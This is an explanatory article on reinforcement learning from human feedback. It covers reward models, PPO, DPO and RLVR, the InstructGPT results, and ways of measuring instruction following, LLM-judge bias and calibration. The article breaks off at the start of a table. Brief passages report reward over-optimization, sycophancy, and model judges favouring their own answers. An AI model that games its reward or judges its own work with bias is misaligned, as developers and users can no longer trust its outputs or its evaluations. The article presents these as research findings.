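# What reinforcement learning from human feedback changes in language models: instruction following, formatting, tone and calibration

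## How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model so that the second model gives its answers higher scores. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Christiano and colleagues used the method on Atari games in 2017, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI credited RLHF when it announced ChatGPT.

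Training on human feedback helps determine whether a chatbot follows the user's instructions, how it formats its answers, what tone it takes and how confident it sounds. Other stages of training also shape these behaviours, and much of the difficulty in studying the subject is separating the effects of each stage.

### What a base model does with a question

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. A model with only this training is called a base model.

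A base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?" The example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the same textbook. By the standard of pretraining, this is a sensible continuation, because questions like this often appear in lists, such as those in quizzes and worksheets. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, similarly explained that the company's base model GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

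*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which GPT-3 was given a short program and asked what one list in it was for. The model wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped without choosing one. It did answer the question in about half of its attempts, so the base model was often able to answer but did not consistently treat the text as a request.

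### Imitating example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies most of that tendency. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the pretraining loss on different text, with one change: the tokens of the prompt do not count towards it, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions. Special markers in the text show where the user's message ends and the answer begins.

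The standard example of the whole pipeline is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained from GPT-3 in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, to write and judge answers. The SFT stage used about 13,000 training prompts. Contractors wrote most of these (11,295, against 1,430 from customers), because customers of a base model rarely sent it plain instructions and the first instruction-following model needed some to train on. The example answers were short, and half of those written for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

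### Learning a score from comparisons

Writing an ideal answer is slow, and many requests have no single ideal answer, so it is easier to pick the better of two. In the second step of InstructGPT's training, labelers ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, most of them from SFT models. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for 4 answers and 36 for 9. Roughly 33,000 prompts therefore give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before ties are removed.

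These pairs train the reward model. It is itself a language model (6 billion parameters in this case), except that its last layer puts out a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and an answer. The training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the labeler's choice. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one, then

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

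and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the color to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+0.37) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 73% of the time. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the correction to the gap is nearly three times as strong, because its size equals the probability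 the model gave to the answer the labeler did not choose.

The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Because the zero point is arbitrary, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. The team also found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass, because pairs from one ranking share answers. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this.

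Human preference labels are noisy. Pairs of training labelers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost. Reward models trained on some of the labelers predicted those labelers' choices 72% of the time and the other labelers' choices 70% of the time. A reward model of this kind therefore matches a labeler's choice about as often as another labeler would, and it probably could not have done much better.

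### Optimizing against the score

The third step needs no new human labels. The model being trained writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores the whole answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the tokens of that answer more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. PPO also clips each update so that no single batch can change the model very much. InstructGPT's third step used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt.

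Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

where the first average runs over prompts and the model's own answers to them. The term $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which compares the probability the model now gives an answer with the probability the SFT model gave it and charges for the difference. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of that log ratio.) The last term, with weight $\gamma$, keeps up ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text.

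The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments. It was trained on answers much like those of the SFT model, and its scores become less reliable as texts differ more from those answers. Without the penalty, optimization would find strange texts that score well without being good answers. In this failure, called over-optimization, the measured reward keeps rising after the behaviour it is meant to represent has stopped improving.

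OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, a fairly weak penalty. At that value, one extra point of reward, enough for a predicted 73% preference, offsets a total log ratio of 50. In an answer of 100 tokens, that is equivalent to every token becoming about 1.65 times as probable as before.

In early runs, the model lost accuracy on reading-comprehension tests such as SQuADv2 and DROP, and a larger $\beta$ never fully restored it. Adding the pretraining term, which mixes in pretraining text, with $\gamma$ set to 27.8 recovered most of the lost accuracy. The name InstructGPT normally means the version with this term.

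Ouyang and colleagues' SFT baseline trained for 16 passes over the example answers, while the model from which reinforcement learning started trained for only 2, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. That starting model also served as the reference in the KL penalty. The published contrast between "SFT" and "RLHF" is therefore close to a before-and-after comparison, but not an exact one.

Reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest InstructGPT model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues from this difference that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts. Even so, labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert holds a similar view of light training recipes, but he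 rejects the stronger claim, known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, that tuning merely selects the format in which a model presents what it learned in pretraining. He points out that base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. This is a fair objection to the hypothesis as a claim about all later training, but it is weak evidence about human feedback, because a program checks the answers in those experiments and human preferences are not used.

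### Variants of the signal

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. It takes the language model's own log ratio as the reward and puts it into the same pairwise loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

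Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer relative to that copy. Since only the gap counts, the preferred answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, though this figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb and not a measurement. He says that full reinforcement learning generally performs better, but that the evidence is mixed. DPO is training on human feedback when people chose the preferred answers, but it is not RLHF in the strict sense, which requires reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human comparisons. The wider term "preference training" covers both.

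Neither loss depends on who chose the preferred answer, so a language model can do the choosing. Preferences produced this way are AI feedback, whatever the developer calls the procedure. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers against a written list of principles. Lambert remarks that much of the feedback in RLHF today comes from AI, although the method is named for human comparisons. People still contribute indirectly, by writing the principles and often by having made the earlier choices used to train the judging model. The judging model's own biases, such as a preference for long answers, also pass into the model it trains.

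In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's outputs, so RLVR is not human feedback, even though people wrote the tests. The program checks whether the final number in a mathematics answer is right, whether code passes its tests, or whether a text stays under 100 words, and typically gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The optimization can be the same as in RLHF, but there is no learned model of human preferences to exploit. The program rewards only what it checks, so a correct answer scores the same whether its tone is rude or polite.

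### How developers combine the stages now

Few developers of large models still stop at InstructGPT's three steps. Lambert describes two later recipes that have become reference points. The first was used to train Tülu 3, an open model that he and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. It starts with SFT on about 1 million examples, mostly written by other models, then uses DPO on about 1 million preference pairs, and ends with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Lambert says the preference stage makes the model chattier and improves its skills somewhat, while the short RLVR stage especially improves its mathematics.

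DeepSeek R1, from 2025, changes the order and proportions of the training stages. Its training starts with more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning, followed by RLVR on reasoning problems until scores stop rising. The developers then sample many answers from the resulting model and keep the good ones for another round of SFT, on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general requests. This filtering, called rejection sampling, falls between imitation and preference training because the model imitates its own best answers. Only the last stage uses reward models for general preferences, alongside more program checks. Lambert reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow much the same plan.

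The reinforcement learning stage is also growing. For R1 it took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 5% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain the underlying model. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released in November 2025, it ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. According to Lambert, as of 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and developers sometimes train specialized models and merge their weights at the end. Lambert says the newest stage trains models as agents over many turns. The companies behind the leading models have not published full training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the models' behaviour comes from human choices.

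This makes direct comparisons between a base model and a finished one hard to interpret. In Lambert's example, both models are given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with other politicians, executive orders and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, built on the same base, answers in two tidy sentences. Lambert attributes the change to RLHF together with other post-training. But Tülu 3's post-training included SFT, DPO and RLVR, and SFT alone would probably account for most of the visible difference.

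### What one preference carries

All of these recipes keep a preference stage because a comparison marks one of two plausible answers as better, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. SFT raises the probability of one example answer, token by token, without marking which of its features matter. Imitation can convey some of this indirectly (if every example is brief, the model will tend to be brief), but it does not show the model its own typical mistakes. RLHF does, because the low scores go to answers the model has just written.

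A comparison records which answer the labeler preferred, but not why. In the pair about the blue sky, answer A is more exact, more formal, more assured and four words longer than B, and the labeler's choice of A rewards all of these traits at once. Over many pairs, the reward model can learn which traits tend to go with winning, but if the winning answers are usually both more accurate and longer, it has little basis for separating accuracy from length. InstructGPT's labelers also recorded other judgments, such as whether an answer followed the instruction and whether it gave harmful advice, but the pairwise loss does not use them.

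The score also combines the effects of the instructions given to labelers. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when producing training data, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluation. Labelers were also instructed to reward epistemic humility, meaning honest admission of uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their model, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. If they are right, rewarding honesty about uncertainty changed the model's tone and led it to express misplaced doubt.

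Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks for, including what a reasonable reader would take it to imply. A constraint is a condition on the answer beyond its topic, such as a word limit or a required format, and is either met or not. Formatting is the visible structure of an answer, such as headings, lists and bold type, and length is the number of words or tokens. Tone is the attitude the wording conveys, such as warm or blunt, deferential or direct. Its best-known fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers measure confidence using either the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or the confidence it states in its answer, and the two can differ.

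## How a change in behaviour is measured and traced to its cause

To attribute a change in one of these behaviours to human feedback, a researcher needs two models that differ only in that feedback and a measure of the behaviour itself, not of something that happens to come with it. Many published comparisons lack one or the other.

### The ladder of baselines

Researchers usually compare the base model, the base model with a good prompt, the SFT model and the preference-trained model, in that order. Adding a good prompt to the base model shows how much of the behaviour prompting alone can produce. SFT then adds the effect of imitating example answers. Only the last step, from the SFT model to a preference-trained model that started from it, isolates the effect of preference training. Comparing a finished chatbot with an unprompted base model combines all three effects.

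The prompt alone can make a large difference. Two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would make GPT-3 treat a request as an instruction, and the team kept the one with the highest reward-model score. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 without a prefix 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with this prefix only 71% of the time.

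SFT can make an even larger difference without any preference training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. Vicuna-13B, which the team made from it by SFT on conversations shared by users, scored 6.39. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on about 3,000 conversations scored 5.95, against 2.74 for its base model. Its score on a broad test of knowledge rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

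An SFT baseline can also be too weak or too strong. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. These models performed about as well as prompted GPT-3 and worse than the SFT model trained on the labelers' 13,000 or so examples, so preference training would have looked more effective compared with either of them. Vicuna, by contrast, was fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so it probably picked up some effects of preference training. OpenAI also used its reward model to choose which SFT checkpoint to keep. Both practices strengthen the baseline and make the effect of preference training look smaller.

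The machine learning author Sebastian Raschka recommends testing the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) and preference-trained checkpoints on the same held-out prompts. He suggests reporting correctness, format compliance, length and false refusals alongside the win rate, because a more polished style can hide a loss of accuracy.

### What a win rate can and cannot reach

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The formula that links reward scores to preferences also works in reverse. If model A wins a share $p$ of comparisons, the reward gap that would predict this is

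$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For an 85% win rate, the gap is $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. The Elo scale, which public chatbot leaderboards borrowed from chess, uses the same curve in different units, so the gap is $400 \log_{10}(0.85/0.15) \approx 301$ points. A 71% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.90, or 155 Elo points. The hour spent on GPT-3's prompt removed nearly half of InstructGPT's lead on this scale.

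Converting a win rate into a gap between two models treats the gap as the same on every prompt. But a model can have a win rate of 85% because it always wins on 70% of prompts and is evenly matched on the other 30%, or because it is moderately better on every prompt. The win rate alone does not distinguish these cases, and it counts a small but reliable improvement as much as a large one.

Disagreement among raters also limits how high a win rate can go. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Held-out labelers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Suppose a model always wrote the answer that most labelers would prefer. On a pair where a share $q$ of labelers takes the majority view, the model wins with probability $q$, and two labelers chosen at random agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If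 every pair were equally contentious, 72.6% agreement would imply $q \approx 0.84$. If labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the model would win only 72.6% of the time. The best achievable win rate on such pairs is therefore between 73% and 84%, or between 77% and 87% with the held-out labelers.

This ceiling depends on how close the answers are in quality. Labelers agree more when one answer is plainly worse, which is probably why InstructGPT could reach a win rate of 85% against bare GPT-3. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4 as the judge. Its agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. For two neighbouring checkpoints, such as an SFT model and the model trained from it, a win rate of 65% may be a large part of the highest rate possible.

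Labelers also have to guess what the user wanted, because they did not write the prompts. Public voting arenas avoid this problem. On Chatbot Arena, as Zheng and colleagues described it in 2023, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer before seeing their names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. But users choose their own questions, and nobody checks the votes for accuracy. A model can also gain votes through the length and layout of its answers, though researchers have since developed statistical corrections for these effects. The entrants are mostly finished products, so researchers can use an arena to learn which chatbot people prefer, but rarely which stage of training made the difference.

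### Measuring one trait at a time

Researchers collect yes-or-no labels on single traits as well as overall preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Most of these traits were too rare in customers' prompts for the team to find significant differences between models. Even for the common traits, the main results pool models of different sizes.

A program can check constraints such as a two-paragraph limit in place of a rater, and it always gives the same result for the same response. But it will also pass a two-paragraph response on the wrong subject, and there is no comparable test for traits such as warmth or clarity.

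Even when people give yes-or-no labels for specific traits instead of an overall preference, they do not judge each trait separately. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in answers from several models, while other crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Agreement on the error labels, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which take more effort to check. Factual errors also lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes swapped in the same model's answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although being off topic does not make a statement false. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the more specific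 judgements.

Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then annotated 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true rate of each error type. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68.

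The experiment is good evidence about crowdworkers, although the "expert" labels came from people who knew the hypothesis. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF. Hosking and colleagues suggested that RLHF might raise assertiveness more than quality, because Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the models differ in size, base model and training data as well as in the use of RLHF, and the researchers called the evidence preliminary.

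Later work supports the finding about raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined datasets used for RLHF and found that their labellers were biased against expressions of uncertainty, so the problem is not confined to one group of crowdworkers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. When readers can barely detect errors, wording can influence their ratings considerably. It is less clear how much wording influences a developer's own trained labellers, especially if, like OpenAI's, they are instructed to reward honest uncertainty.

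### Language models as judges

LLM judges are cheap enough to use on every checkpoint. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) puts the cost of his best-performing judge at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. The judges' verdicts also need to be checked against people's, and *PromptOps* (2026) argues that this rate of agreement only makes sense when compared with how often people agree with each other.

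The most often quoted figure for agreement between a model judge and people comes from MT-Bench. On the first question of each pair, GPT-4 agreed with human raters, mostly graduate students, 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, which removes more than a third of the votes. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Soumik tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on 400 of the same human comparisons, also counting ties. The best combination of model and prompting method, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice with the answers in both orders, reached 71.0%, a modest improvement on GPT-4's 66%.

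Agreement between model judges and people can be much lower in specialized fields. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to real clinical questions from four systems: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the medical tool OpenEvidence. The three general models judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the others. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), the average match with the physicians' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Ranking four systems is a coarse test, since swapping two adjacent systems changes the score by 0.33. OpenEvidence, which ranked first, also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys.

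The physicians were not a reliable standard either. They agreed with each other 74–77% of the time, but correcting for chance agreement lowered this to 23–38% on four of the five criteria and 9% on how easy an answer was to verify.

Combining several judges does not solve the problem, because judges that share biases do not cancel out each other's errors. In Feng and colleagues' study, the judges' combined verdict had an agreement score of −0.07 with the physicians' rankings. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers answers containing advertising, the majority vote of eight LLM judges matched human labels (A, B or tie) only about half the time. A small model trained on human preferences for this task did better.

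Researchers have measured several of these biases directly:

- **Position.** In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Soumik found almost no position bias in his newer judges.
- **Length.** Zheng and colleagues padded numbered lists with reworded copies of their own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time. Among Soumik's judges, Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.
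- **Formatting.** Soumik's judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time, and GPT-4o was close to the human rate.
- **Assertiveness.** In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer sound more confident shifted judges' verdicts towards it by 0–2 percentage points under the most resistant judging prompt and by 8–14 points under the least resistant.

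The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model's answers, is harder to interpret. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions and rank all the answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it, and all eight models showed the effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list and then score the selections. The models did not favour their own selections after the team controlled for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. However, telling a judge that a selection was "your own",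 rather than another model's, raised the score by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points out of 7, whether or not the label was true.

Both results can be right. Chae and colleagues' selections contained no text written by the models, so there was no style to favour and no factual claim to agree with. In the clinical study, a model that favours a certain drug will recommend it when writing and also rate it well when judging, without needing to recognize its own writing. Ansari and colleagues compared the judges only with each other, so their study cannot show which judge was closest to a physician's view. In either case, a developer who trains on one model's preferences and also uses that model as the judge is partly measuring how well the training copied those preferences.

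### Measuring calibration

Calibration needs different measures, because no single answer is well or badly calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome:

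$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30 in the first group and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one $0.9^2 = 0.81$, giving a group average of 0.33. At 60%, each right answer contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, giving a group average of 0.24. The Brier score for all twenty answers is 0.285.

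A model that is right 60% of the time could reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) to zero by assigning 60% confidence to every answer. But its confidence would then be useless for deciding which answers to check, because it would be the same for right and wrong answers. Another model with the same accuracy might give ten answers at 90% confidence and get nine right, and ten at 30% and get three right. Its ECE would also be zero, but a user could rely on the first group and check the second.

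| Confidence and results | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%: 6 of 10 right; 60%: 6 of 10 right | 60% | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 60% every time: 12 of 20 right | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90%: 9 of 10 right; 30%: 3 of 10 right | 60% | 0 | 0.15 |

The Brier score separates the last two models because it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some researchers measure that ability separately with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as expected from assigning confidence at random.

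ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. If six of ten answers given at 80% confidence are right, and eight of ten given at 60%, each set is off by 20 points. In one group, the twenty answers average 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so the measured error is zero. The Brier score needs no groups, but it changes with accuracy. If a model's stated confidence always equals its accuracy, and that accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.16 even though its calibration was perfect throughout. A lower Brier score after preference training may therefore mean only that the model gets more answers right.

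## Instruction following as judged by people

The best-known evidence that RLHF improves instruction following comes from OpenAI's 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT. Labelers judged responses from the base model, the base model with a good prompt, the SFT model and the RLHF model to the same kinds of request, so the results show roughly what each stage added.

### How OpenAI tested InstructGPT

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of summaries to train a summarizing model. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to the much wider range of tasks that customers typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for trying out its models. Labelers classified about 46% of the prompts as requests for a new piece of text, such as a story, 12% as open questions, 11% as requests for ideas, and only 4% as requests for a summary. More than 96% of the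 data was in English.

The test prompts came from customers who had not contributed to the training data. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which OpenAI chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had particular traits.

Customers had written these prompts for an early version of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, most of which were not phrased as instructions. The results changed little, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

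### What the labelers preferred

The table shows how often labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT in direct comparisons with versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| Opponent | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with an instruction-following prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on labelers' example answers (SFT) | 73.4 ± 2% |

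The comparison with the SFT model comes closest to isolating the effect of human preferences. The 73.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.0. It is also close to the maximum possible, which would be 73–84% if labelers disagreed about these pairs as often as they did about the pairs OpenAI used to measure agreement.

The win rates are inconsistent with a single quality score for each model. Against the SFT model, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN model won 29.8%, and the T0 model won 26.8%. If each model had a single score, these figures would predict that InstructGPT beats the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88% of the time, but the actual rates were 78% and 79%. Noisy labels would produce this pattern, because they lower the win rate of a model that is much better than its opponent. Adding up gaps from separate comparisons can therefore overstate the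 total improvement.

FLAN and T0 did poorly partly because they are collections of academic language tasks, which tend to have answers that a program can score. Classification and question answering are tasks of this kind, but they made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Training mattered more than size in this evaluation. Labelers preferred even the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3 had the instruction-following prompt.

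Held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the roughly 40 labelers whose choices were used to train it. This rules out the possibility that the model learned only those individuals' tastes, but both groups came from the same two vendors, and neither had written the prompts. The evaluation did not include customers' own judgments of whether InstructGPT had done what they wanted.

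### What imitation had already achieved

Labelers found that InstructGPT attempted the correct task more often than GPT-3, followed explicit constraints more often and gave answers more suitable for a customer assistant. It also invented facts less often on closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information in the supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues reported rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3.

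These comparisons with GPT-3 combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement separates them for two of the traits, with results pooled across model sizes:

| Trait | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Invents facts on closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

Imitation (SFT) accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in suitability. It also cut the rate of invented facts to 8%, but the RLHF model's rate was more than twice as high. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, while the announcement gives 17% and does not explain the difference. Both figures are well above the SFT model's rate. The headline claim that InstructGPT invents facts about half as often as GPT-3 is true, but it wrongly attributes the improvement to human preferences instead of the example answers.

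In one of the paper's examples, the prompt supplied a news passage and asked for one positive and one negative trend in the job market, as bullet points with a capital letter and a period. GPT-3 ignored the request and continued the article with made-up statistics. InstructGPT produced two correctly formatted bullet points, but the first suggested that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, when according to the passage the pace of gains had slowed. The labeler's own example answer gave the fall in the jobless rate, from 15% to 8.4%.

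Length may explain part of the difference between SFT and RLHF. The labelers' example answers were short, and a short answer has less room for invented facts. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model wrote very short or degenerate responses in a separate test. Labelers may also have chosen fuller answers without checking every addition against the source, especially because their training instructions put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. OpenAI did not test either explanation.

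Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The introduction to the InstructGPT paper says that the model gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, while the results section calls the improvements "small but significant". The detailed scores partly support both descriptions. Averaged over three ways of prompting, the 175B InstructGPT was truthful and informative 50% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-3. For the 1.3B models, the share rose only from 21% to 29%, and with two of the three prompts InstructGPT's answers were true slightly less often than GPT-3's. The scoring method may also matter, because the results section refers to human evaluations, while the detailed scores come from models trained to judge the answers.

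SFT contributed almost nothing on this test. The 175B SFT model also averaged 24%, although it was better than GPT-3 at avoiding false statements. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, 51.5% of the SFT model's answers were true but only 27.1% were both true and informative, so nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. InstructGPT's figures were 71.2% and 68.9%. A preference for fuller answers could explain both this gain and the rise in invented facts, because a model that says more will give more information about misconceptions and also add more to a summary.

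### Losses on other tasks

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some standard language tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt contains no worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and the translation score measures overlap with reference translations. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in RTE, it judges whether a statement follows from a passage.

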